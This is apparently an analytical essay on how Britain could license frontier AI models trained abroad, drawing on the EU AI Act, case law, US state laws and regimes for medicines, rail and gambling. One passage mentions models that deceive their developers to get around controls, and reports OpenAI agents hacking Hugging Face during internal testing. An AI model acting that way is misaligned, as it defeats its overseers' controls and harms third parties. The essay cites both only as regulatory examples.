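The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of two numbers). The developer must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Crossing the threshold brings extra duties, but the developer doesn't need a licence.

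Suppose the US company trains a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, in which case only that part counts.)

A regulator could check the figure against the hardware. Say the company used 12,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them at 40% of full speed. They would perform 4.8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and finish in 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. If the company declared only 10²⁵ operations for the same chips and time, the chips would have to have run at about 11% of full speed, and the regulator could ask why.

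The measure becomes much weaker with distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the company uses its large model to generate 5 trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains a model with 40 billion weights on them.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| The large model writes the answers | 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) | 4 × 10²⁴ |
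| The small model trains on them | 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |

The first row uses two operations per weight per token because running a model takes about a third as much computing as training it. The total is roughly half the EU threshold, even though it includes the computing used to generate the training material. The small model may still have picked up much of the large model's skill, including skills that worried the regulator.

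Parliament could count the large model's training as well, but then every model distilled from a frontier model would need a licence, even one that runs on a phone. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models only if they came from a frontier model and the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. A regulator might not know that distillation had happened, since a rival could collect the frontier model's answers through an ordinary paid account.

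The training total leaves out computing used after training. The company's large model needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If the company lets it write a million tokens, most of them working that the user never sees, the figure rises a thousandfold to 8 × 10¹⁷, but the training total is still 3.6 × 10²⁵. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that the model solved more hard maths problems when it had more computing for each one. So a model tested with little computing may turn out to be more capable when a customer pays for more.

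A threshold is still useful for deciding who has to talk to the regulator, because it spares nearly all companies and is hard to cross by accident. Parliament would need to give the regulator power to regulate smaller models that tests showed to be dangerous. The safety case would also have to state the largest inference budget the developer had tested.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The High Court has already considered a model trained abroad, in the copyright case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, an English company, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave her decision in November 2025.

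By then Getty had dropped its claim about training, accepting that there was no evidence any of the training took place in the UK. Copyright is territorial, so copying infringes UK copyright only if it happens in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty had pursued the claim because some of Stability's staff and contractors worked in Britain. Stability's limited records made it hard to establish what had happened where, but its witnesses then testified fairly convincingly that all the training ran on cloud servers abroad.

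The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train outside the UK and stay beyond the reach of its copyright law. That is a fair reading of how Getty's case ended, but the court never ruled on the point. Getty pursued the claim until closing submissions and then abandoned it, and the judge had the court's order record this so that nobody could later suggest she had decided it. In July 2026, by contrast, the Delhi High Court accepted jurisdiction over OpenAI's training abroad, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has appealed, according to Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026).

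Getty's remaining copyright claim was about the finished model. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 restricts importing and dealing in an "article" that is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can count if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such an article.

Stability replied that an article has to be a physical object, but the judge found that an electronic copy could be an article. Courts normally read statutes in the light of later technology, and she saw no reason why Parliament would have wanted to protect authors against copies on a floppy disk but not against copies in the cloud.

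Getty still lost, because the judge held that a model which has never stored a copyright work isn't an infringing copy, even if its developer copied such works to make it. Training had changed the weights, but they had never contained the photographs. An expert witness pointed out that one of the training datasets took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions came to 3.44 gigabytes, around 64,000 times less.

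In case she was wrong about that, she also made findings about how the model had reached Britain. Several versions could be downloaded from Hugging Face, and she accepted that downloading one to a computer in the UK counted as importing it under the Act. There may have been millions of downloads. Stability also offered the model through DreamStudio, a website that ran on servers outside the UK. Getty accepted that using DreamStudio did not import the model, because the user never received a copy.

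In December 2025 the High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal. She called the legal point novel and said it could have far-reaching effects for AI models and other software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. On 23 November, Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still referred to "the current appeal".

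None of this decides what a frontier AI licence could cover, because the judge was interpreting a copyright statute from 1988 and an AI Act could have its own definitions. But drafters can still learn from the case. Unless the Act said otherwise, a ban on importing an unlicensed model might cover a download in Manchester but not the use of a model in an Irish data centre to answer users in Leeds. Even a long trial never properly settled where the company had trained its model, so a licensing regime should require developers to record where they train their models from the start.

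The case also shows how quickly a licensed version would go out of date. The judge had to consider versions 1, 2 and XL of Stable Diffusion separately, and decide who was legally responsible for the earliest ones, which grew out of university research in Germany. By December 2025, when she decided who could appeal, Stability had retired every version at issue.

### How Britain licenses medicines made abroad

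The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 generally ban anyone from selling or supplying a medicine in the UK without a marketing authorisation, which is a licence for the product. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) assesses the evidence that a medicine is safe, effective and of good quality. The company can develop and make the medicine abroad, because the ban applies to selling or supplying it in the UK.

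The foreign factory doesn't need a British manufacturing licence, but the application for authorisation has to name it, and the MHRA can refuse the application if the factory falls short of accepted standards. Its inspectors visit some factories abroad and rely on trusted foreign regulators for others. A company that refuses to let the inspectors in risks losing access to the British market. Importers also need a licence, and a qualified person has to certify each batch before it goes on sale.

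An AI regulator could treat training in the same way. It could not stop the run in Texas, but it could refuse to license the model for release in Britain unless the company showed how it had trained the model, protected the weights and supervised internal use. The MHRA similarly has no say over whether a clinical trial goes ahead in the United States, but it can reject the results if the company ran the trial badly. A company with no plans to sell in Britain, however, would have no reason to comply.

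Medicines law also sets stricter rules for bigger changes. A company can make some minor changes and tell the MHRA afterwards, but it needs approval before making major ones, and a different active ingredient needs a new application. AI developers could likewise report a small correction to a model, but wait for approval before giving it a powerful new tool. However, nobody can yet test a model and list everything it can do, whereas chemists can test whether a pill contains the authorised amount of the authorised ingredient.

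The authorisation also states what the medicine is for. Doctors may use their professional judgement to prescribe it for something else, but the manufacturer can't advertise it for that use. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the doctor, and its users choose a new purpose with every request.

### When anyone can make a perfect copy

Medicines regulation depends on pills being difficult to make. Every dose has to be made in a factory, and most pass through an importer, a wholesaler and a pharmacy, all of which the MHRA can inspect. Aviation has a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves the manufacturer to build copies of it. The second approval is necessary because a factory can build a good design badly.

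Each copy of a model is identical to the original, so a regulator that had licensed the weights would not need to inspect the copying. But it would have no factories or importers through which to control the supply, as a medicines regulator does. Medicine that someone brings home from holiday for their own use eventually runs out, but a person who downloads a model can use it indefinitely and pass it on to a million others.

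A licence for an open-weight model would be effective only if it were required before publication. The safety case couldn't rely on safeguards, because users can remove them, or on monitoring, because the developer won't see what users do. It would have to assume that capable strangers will fine-tune the model, give it tools and run it for as long as they can afford. This is stricter than the offshore rule that a drilling rig's safety case must cover every operation the rig can perform, since the developer would also have to cover operations that other people might add later. In most cases, the developer could argue only that the model isn't capable enough to cause a serious accident, whatever anyone does to it.

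Revoking the licence after publication would do little. Stability has retired the versions of Stable Diffusion in the Getty case, but people in Britain who downloaded them may still have copies that work as well as before.

Modified versions would make the licence even harder to apply. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists what can be derived from a single open-weight model, including fine-tuned versions, other models distilled from its outputs, and systems of agents built around it. If each significant change needed approval, thousands of hobbyists and researchers would have to apply, and most would have no safety team to write a safety case. If no changes needed approval, a company could publish a harmless model with a licence and leave others to make it dangerous.

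Developers also issue what they call licences, but these are private permissions to use the files and don't involve a regulator. The same paper found that 17.8% of models came with custom licences containing rules on acceptable use, and a further 3.4%, from Google's Gemma family, had a separate use policy. A developer can sue someone who breaks these terms, if it can find that person and thinks it worth the expense. The terms are unlikely to deter a criminal group that has downloaded the weights.

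Parliament could concentrate on the businesses that handle many copies. It could ban companies from hosting an unlicensed model for British customers or building one into a product sold in Britain, and require large download sites to remove unlicensed weights. These companies are identifiable, have assets, and can check a model's licence as an importer checks a medicine's. The person in Manchester with a copy on two servers would still be out of reach in practice, so the licensing regime would depend heavily on the company that chose to publish the weights.

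## Could the licence attach to the developer?

A model licence would depend heavily on the company that publishes the weights, so Parliament might do better to license the company. The regulator would assess how a developer trains, tests, guards and uses all its models, much as ONR assesses a nuclear operator's staff, money and management before granting a site licence. Nobody would have to decide when a model had changed enough to need new permission. Parliament would still have to say which developers needed a licence, and why a company in California should apply for a British one.

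### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the rules for frontier AI should mainly target large developers rather than particular models or uses. They were writing about American law, before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office. They leave open how strict the rules should be, from requiring developers to publish information to something like nuclear regulation. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

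Some of the dangers they describe don't come from any one model, so tests of a finished model wouldn't reveal them. A developer might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly scrap the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. A regulator that assessed each model separately might pass both, while one that regulated the company could ask who had access to the two together.

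One argument for attaching the licence to the developer rests on a comparison with banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time. This suits drugs because each takes years to develop, and what the manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill riskier. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so many of the rules attach to the bank. The comparison works well for a model that the developer runs for its customers, since the developer could weaken the monitoring or lose the weights at any time. It works badly for an open-weight model, which, like a pill, is out of the developer's control once released.

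Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that companies change more slowly than models. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. That month, OpenAI introduced o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many larger models at maths and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. OpenAI was one of the largest developers before and after these releases.

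A spending test also gives developers no reason to avoid testing their models for dangerous abilities. If the rules applied only to models with such abilities, a developer could stay outside them by not looking for any. The regulator could also ask for regular reports on everything the company was training, storing or using, so it would not matter legally whether a revised model counted as new.

### Small firms, split companies and bad releases

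A test based on spending will miss a small firm with a dangerous model. The distilled model in the last section's example took 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, including those used to generate its training material, or about 3.6 million chip-hours on the chips in that example. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost roughly $7 million, less than a hundredth of the $1 billion trigger. Wages and failed experiments would add to this, but a start-up could spend ten times as much and still be well below the trigger.

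Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this is a serious objection, but argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They suggest that governments might write separate rules for firms behind the frontier if there were few enough of them. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous models spread more widely than that. They suggest spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, and doubt that restrictions on possessing powerful models would work without close cooperation between countries.

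A large developer might also try to avoid the licence by splitting its research among several companies, each below the threshold. This objection is weaker, because banking and employment law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. A regulator would also probably notice the split, because so few companies can train a frontier model.

The harder problem is that a well-run company can still release a bad model. If the regulator approves only the company, it may never have to approve or refuse a particular release. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers disclose major decisions that could add substantially to capabilities or risks, but disclosure doesn't stop a release. The nuclear regime suggests a better answer. ONR licenses a company, then sets hold points at which the company needs further agreement. A licensed AI developer could likewise need the regulator's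 agreement before taking a step that its safety case didn't cover. This would again raise the question of which changes matter, though only for some of the company's decisions.

### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. The texts are *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

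All three use a mixed test. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and summarise their risk assessments and results when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

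| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Filing that a large developer needs to operate in the state | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
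| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

None of these laws requires a regulator to approve a safety case before a developer trains or releases a model. New York and Illinois come closest to a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lets the state reject it because the company's safety work is poor. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue.

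*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, American developers may already need permission in practice to release a model, with no published test for getting it.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an audit. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and can't be paid a fee that depends on its findings. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a state Assembly committee analysis, but lawmakers dropped the requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final New York text also left audits out.

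Even in Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means having a framework and following it. A developer that followed a weak framework could get a clean report. An oil company must also obey procedures it wrote itself, but the offshore regulator has to accept them first. Under the state laws, a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers has gone back on or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

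The mixed test also has gaps. The US company's large model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so whatever the company earned, none of the three laws would cover it unless it trained a model with nearly three times as many operations. A revenue test can miss a well-funded company with no product to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025 without releasing a product. A company like that could train a huge model, use it only internally and never have to send a state its quarterly summaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a company.

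### Safety certificates for train operators

Britain already has a safety permission, the railway safety certificate, that attaches to a company running a changing set of machines. Regulation 3 of *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* bans anyone from operating a train on the mainline railway without a safety management system and a current safety certificate, except on stretches closed for engineering work. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) publishes detailed manuals for companies applying for a certificate.

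The application describes how the company manages safety. Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's track, also needs a certificate for the trains it runs itself, such as maintenance machines. Its *Safety Certificate Application* (2022), a 38-page document supporting its reapplication, matches the company's arrangements to the regulator's criteria. The regulator, ORR, doesn't approve each journey, but new types of train normally need a separate authorisation before they enter service.

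A British AI regime could copy this combination. The developer would hold a certificate covering its security, internal use and testing, and would need a separate authorisation for a model that went well beyond its previous ones. Routine updates would need only the certificate, as routine journeys do.

The rail regime is less useful as a model for licensing foreign companies. A French operator that wants to run trains to London needs a British certificate, which belongs to the company but is required because its trains will use British track. ORR can examine how the company manages safety, but has no say over its trains between Paris and Lyon.

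### What a London office decides

Several frontier developers employ people in Britain. DeepMind began in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its own Brain research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis runs from London. OpenAI chose London for its first office outside the United States in 2023, and Anthropic has an office there. Meta and Microsoft also employ AI researchers in the city. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, has no known British office.

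The staff of a British office or research team don't necessarily decide what happens to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and nothing public suggests that their London staff decide whether to train or release a flagship model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has its leadership and much of its research in London. But Google owns the data centres and sells the products, and the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, has earned its income largely by doing research for other companies in the group.

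Parliament could require a licence from any company incorporated in Britain that develops frontier models, wherever the training happens. This rule would have covered Stability AI, an English company that trained Stable Diffusion on servers abroad, if its models had been powerful enough. It would also put the greatest burden on the companies that do the most in Britain. To avoid the licence, Google could move Google DeepMind's research contracts to an American subsidiary, and OpenAI could limit its London office to sales and policy.

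For a model trained and held in the United States, a London subsidiary would struggle to be a "controlling mind" in ONR's sense. It would need the authority to refuse a training run that the parent wanted, the power to cut off access to the weights, and staff who knew how the model had been trained and what its tested limits were. A parent that owns all the shares can normally remove the subsidiary's directors by a simple vote, so it might do that the first time they refused something important. EDF could also replace its British directors, but the Sizewell reactor would still be in Suffolk, where British staff would run it and ONR's inspectors could watch them.

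A subsidiary could have real control over only the British service. It might decide which version of the model customers get, what safeguards apply to them and when to switch the service off. Parliament could license it for that, but the licence would not cover the parent's training or internal use of the model.

Parliament could also make foreign developers set up a British company to hold the licence. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has a similar policy. It generally expects a foreign bank with many ordinary British depositors to serve them through a British subsidiary with its own capital. This protects depositors because money the subsidiary holds in London can't also be in New York. Model weights can be copied, so holding a copy in London would do nothing to secure the one in California.

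The duty would still make a foreign developer easier to deal with. The regulator would have a company to fine, directors to prosecute, and staff who could explain the model, as ONR wants from foreign reactor designers. It could require the company to keep test results in Britain, as a foreign rig owner must keep its safety documents at a British address. To stop the parent setting up an empty shell, Parliament could demand insurance or a deposit. None of this would give the British company any more control over the model.

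### Internal use in California

In the running example, the US company's staff use the model internally in California before anyone in Britain can access it. A licence held by the London subsidiary wouldn't cover this internal use, because the subsidiary isn't doing it. Britain could regulate it only by claiming authority over the parent company's conduct abroad.

Parliament has made such claims before. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company that carries on any part of its business in the UK can commit an offence by failing to prevent bribery on its behalf, wherever the company was incorporated and wherever the bribe was paid. A similar AI law could make it an offence for a company with business in Britain to use a frontier model internally, anywhere, without a licence. But the Ministry of Justice says in its guidance on the Act that having a British subsidiary doesn't by itself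 mean that the parent carries on business here. An AI law would need to settle that point expressly, or developers could avoid needing a licence by putting all their British business into a subsidiary.

The American state laws also reach a company's conduct elsewhere, through a fairly slight connection to the state. New York's Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means almost every major developer in the world. Once New Yorkers can use its model, a large enough developer must tell New York about the risks of using that model internally in California, though it doesn't need permission to take those risks.

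Britain can't simply rely on California to watch internal use. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers' assessments of internal use public, but the final law has them send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law lets the state pass reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government and to state bodies, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

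The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers certain deaths and injuries, harm on a catastrophic scale, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during internal testing, apparently without killing or injuring anyone. A developer might not have to report a similar attack unless its agents had deceived it in a way that showed this greater risk.

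Some internal use does happen in Britain. If OpenAI's London researchers try out an unreleased model that runs in Texas, Parliament could require a licence for their use of it in Britain. The company could avoid the requirement by giving its London staff only released models, which would make London a worse place to do AI research without making the model any safer.

A company licence has one advantage here over a model licence, because it continues between releases. Suppose the US company gets a British licence when it first sells its service in Britain. Its staff have already used that first model internally for months, so the licence comes too late to affect that use. But the company already holds the licence when it trains its next model, and the conditions could require it to report on training and internal use in the United States before release. Breaking those conditions would put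 its existing British business at risk, though this would not affect a company with no British business.

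## Could the licence attach to supply to users in Britain?

Parliament could ban anyone from supplying a frontier model to people in Britain without a licence. The licence would then attach to the act of supply rather than to a building, a model or a company. A US company would need one to serve customers in Britain, even if it had no staff or servers there. Foreign drug manufacturers are already in much the same position under medicines law.

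An act abroad can be connected with Britain in two ways. A company may aim it at Britain, for example by advertising here and charging in pounds, or its effects may reach Britain unintentionally, as the fallout from Chernobyl did. Parliament can legislate on either basis, but a licence works much better when it applies to acts aimed at Britain, because a company has to know before it acts that it needs permission. A law based on effects mostly helps after the harm, when a court can punish the company or make it pay compensation.

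### Why the Act would have to mention foreign companies

When a statute doesn't say how far it reaches, British courts presume that Parliament did not mean to regulate what foreigners do abroad. Lawyers call this the presumption against extraterritorial effect. Part of the reason is courtesy between states, since Britain would object if the US Congress regulated what British firms do in Britain.

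The leading recent case involved KBR, Inc, an American engineering company. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates major fraud and bribery, was looking into KBR's British subsidiary and wanted documents that the parent held in the United States. Section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987 lets the SFO order the person under investigation "or any other person" to produce documents, and refusing is a crime. In July 2017, the SFO handed such an order to one of the parent's senior executives at a meeting in London.

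The High Court upheld the order in 2018. It read the section as covering foreign companies with a sufficient connection to the UK, according to *SFO's International Investigatory Powers Curbed in Supreme Court Ruling* (Alford and Rodgers, 2021). The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). It held that the 1987 Act didn't extend the power to foreign companies abroad, and it refused to add a test of sufficient connection that Parliament hadn't written. Lawyer Monthly quotes the judges as applying the presumption because KBR, Inc was not a UK company and had never had a registered office or carried on business in the country.

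The SFO can still make a British company hand over documents it keeps abroad, as Morrison & Foerster's *Serious Fraud Office Document Requests Not Effective Against Non-UK Companies* (2021) points out. An AI regulator with a similar power could therefore demand test results that a developer's London subsidiary stored on a server in Texas, but not results held only by the American parent.

Parliament can displace the presumption with one sentence, as Article 13 of the offshore Order does for companies working on oil platforms. Courts sometimes infer the same intention from a statute's purpose, but a drafter would be unwise to rely on that. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a liquidator could pursue people abroad for helping a British company to trade fraudulently, because a liquidator's job is to recover what the company is owed, wherever it is.

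Showing a model's replies on British screens might not be enough either. In 2010 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who had published racist material on a website hosted in California. The foreign server was no defence because they had done much of the work in England. The US company, by contrast, does all its work abroad, and only the user is in Britain.

An AI Act would need to say expressly that its ban applied to any developer, wherever it was incorporated and wherever its model ran. The regulator's power to demand information would need the same wording. Otherwise, the regulator would be in the SFO's position whenever it investigated a foreign company that hadn't applied for a licence. Applicants would be less of a problem, because they would have to hand over documents to get the licence.

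### Three laws that reach foreign companies

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of business, even free of charge. The Act's introductory recitals mention supply by download and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. A developer that serves users in Berlin from Texas is therefore covered.

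These providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If it thinks the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The representative needs no authority over the model, so its role is much smaller than that of the controlling mind ONR requires.

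The Act doesn't require approval before release, but a provider must give notice within two weeks of its model crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, which may be during training. So a law that depends on supply can impose duties before supply begins, if the company intends to supply. A developer that hadn't decided where to sell its model could reasonably dispute when the duty started.

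UK data protection law uses both kinds of connection. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) covers a company with no British establishment if it handles personal data in connection with offering goods or services to people in the UK or monitoring their behaviour here. The company must handle the data lawfully and usually has to appoint a UK representative. It doesn't normally need permission, but must consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, if its own assessment shows a high risk that it can't reduce.

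The case of Clearview AI, a US company, tested the rule on monitoring. McCarron's *Clearview AI* says the company collected billions of images from the public internet, including images of UK residents, to build a facial recognition database for foreign clients' national security and criminal investigations. The ICO issued enforcement and penalty notices on 18 May 2022, and Bloomberg Law's *UK Court Upholds Most of Enforcement Against Clearview AI* (2025) reports a fine of £7.5 million. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 the First-tier Tribunal found that its work for foreign police and governments fell outside UK data protection law.

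The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 7 October 2025, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that the law covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring by somebody else, so Clearview could fall within it even if only its clients did the monitoring. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* explains that monitoring can also be passive, and can include collecting, sorting and storing data that someone might later use to profile a person.

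The Upper Tribunal then sent the case back for the First-tier Tribunal to decide Clearview's appeal against the notices themselves. A&O Shearman noted reports that Clearview would challenge the Upper Tribunal's ruling. More than three years after the fine, the two sides had argued only about whether the ICO had the power to impose it.

British law can therefore reach a company whose customers are all abroad, and Parliament could extend that reach to a developer whose agents interfere with computers in Britain. But Clearview could hardly collect faces from the whole public internet without collecting British ones, whereas a developer testing an agent in California may not know that it will touch a British computer. If Britain required a licence in case that happened, it would in effect require one for every such test in the world.

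Finance has a different rule, based on how much British firms depend on a supplier. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company, including one based abroad, as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must map the people and technology its services depend on, test how it would cope with disruption, and report serious incidents to the financial regulators.

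If most British banks came to rely on the US company's model, the Treasury could designate the company as a critical supplier. The rules would then cover its services to financial firms, mainly to keep those services running. They would apply to the company late, because a supplier becomes critical only after many firms depend on it. In January 2026, a year after the detailed rules took effect, the Commons Treasury Committee complained that ministers had not yet designated any suppliers.

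| Law | Connection with the UK or EU | Main duties | Permission needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Documentation and a representative, plus testing and incident reports for models with systemic risk | No, but the provider must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
| UK GDPR | Offering goods or services to people in the UK, or monitoring their behaviour there | Lawful handling of personal data, and usually a representative | Not normally |
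| Critical third parties regime | Services that the UK financial system depends on | Managing risks, testing and incident reports | No, and duties start after designation |

### Licensing gambling websites by their customers

British gambling law requires a foreign company to get a licence before it serves customers in Britain. Until November 2014, a gambling website needed a British licence only if some of its equipment was in Great Britain, so operators could serve British customers from places such as Gibraltar without one. The Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014 extended the requirement to operators with no equipment in Great Britain if people there use their services. Such an operator commits an offence by operating without a licence only if it knew, or should have known, that people in Britain were using its service or were likely to.

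Before 2014, a gambling operator could avoid needing a British licence by moving its computers abroad, and a data centre licence would have the same weakness. Under the newer rule, an operator can avoid the licence only by turning British customers away.

Gambling is easier to police in one respect, because the operator takes money from its customers and usually has to check their age and identity. A developer can offer a free chatbot without learning its users' names.

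### What a British supply licence would say

An AI Act could combine the gambling rule with the offshore requirement for a safety case. In outline, it might say:

1. Nobody may supply a frontier AI model to users in the UK without a licence from the regulator.
2. Supply means letting people in the UK send requests to the model or download its weights, directly or through another company's product, whether or not they pay.
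3. The ban applies to a developer of any nationality, wherever its model runs, if it knows or should know that people in the UK are likely to use the model.
4. The developer must apply at least three months before supply begins, submit a safety case and appoint a representative with a British address.
5. The safety case must cover the model and its safeguards as British users will get them, and explain how the developer trained, tested and protected the model.
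6. The developer needs further approval for any change that is material to the safety case.
7. No business may offer people in the UK a product built on an unlicensed frontier model.

The American parent could hold the licence. It knows how it trained the model and can change it, so this would avoid the main weakness of licensing a London subsidiary. The representative would receive letters and keep documents, but would not be treated as controlling the model.

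Courts already have some experience of the question in clause 3. In a 2024 trade mark case, the Supreme Court decided that Amazon's American website had targeted British shoppers, partly because it told British visitors that it was showing them goods that would ship to the UK. An AI developer might show a similar aim by charging in pounds, advertising in Britain or signing contracts with British firms. A developer that took reasonable steps to exclude British users wouldn't become a supplier just because someone in Britain hid his location with a virtual private network. An American using her existing account on a week's visit to London shouldn't make the developer a supplier either, and the Act could say so.

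The Act would also need an exception for official testing. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some frontier models before release. Giving its staff access would count as supply under clause 2, so without an exception the ban would stop the Institute from testing an unlicensed model. Some developers also give a few trusted companies early access, and a regulator could offer a limited licence for that.

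### Running the US company through the draft

| What happens | Does it need a supply licence? |
|---|---|
| The company trains its model in Texas | No |
| Its staff use the model internally in California | No |
| A data centre in Ireland answers users in Leeds | Yes, before the service opens |
| The company publishes a smaller open-weight version | Yes, if that version counts as a frontier model |
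| A Bristol firm builds the model into software for solicitors | Yes |
| A Toronto firm builds the model into software and has 40 British customers | Only if the company should have known about them |
| A New York bank uses the model to write letters to customers in Britain | No |

The supply licence covers the Irish service best. The open-weight version is harder to cover, because even if the company refuses downloads from British addresses, someone in another country can copy the files and post them elsewhere. The company would probably argue that it had not supplied anyone in Britain, but the regulator could reply under clause 3 that a company which publishes weights worldwide should expect people in Britain to get them. A court might well agree, which would make the British licence a condition of publishing a frontier model's weights anywhere. American developers would object.

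The Bristol firm's customers may not know that the US company is involved. A solicitor pastes a contract into the firm's software, which sends the text to the data centre in Ireland and displays the reply. The US company has a contract with the firm and can easily ask where the firm's customers are. If the US company has no licence, clause 7 also stops the Bristol firm from selling the product. The firm has a British office and British staff, so the regulator can deal with it without going to California.

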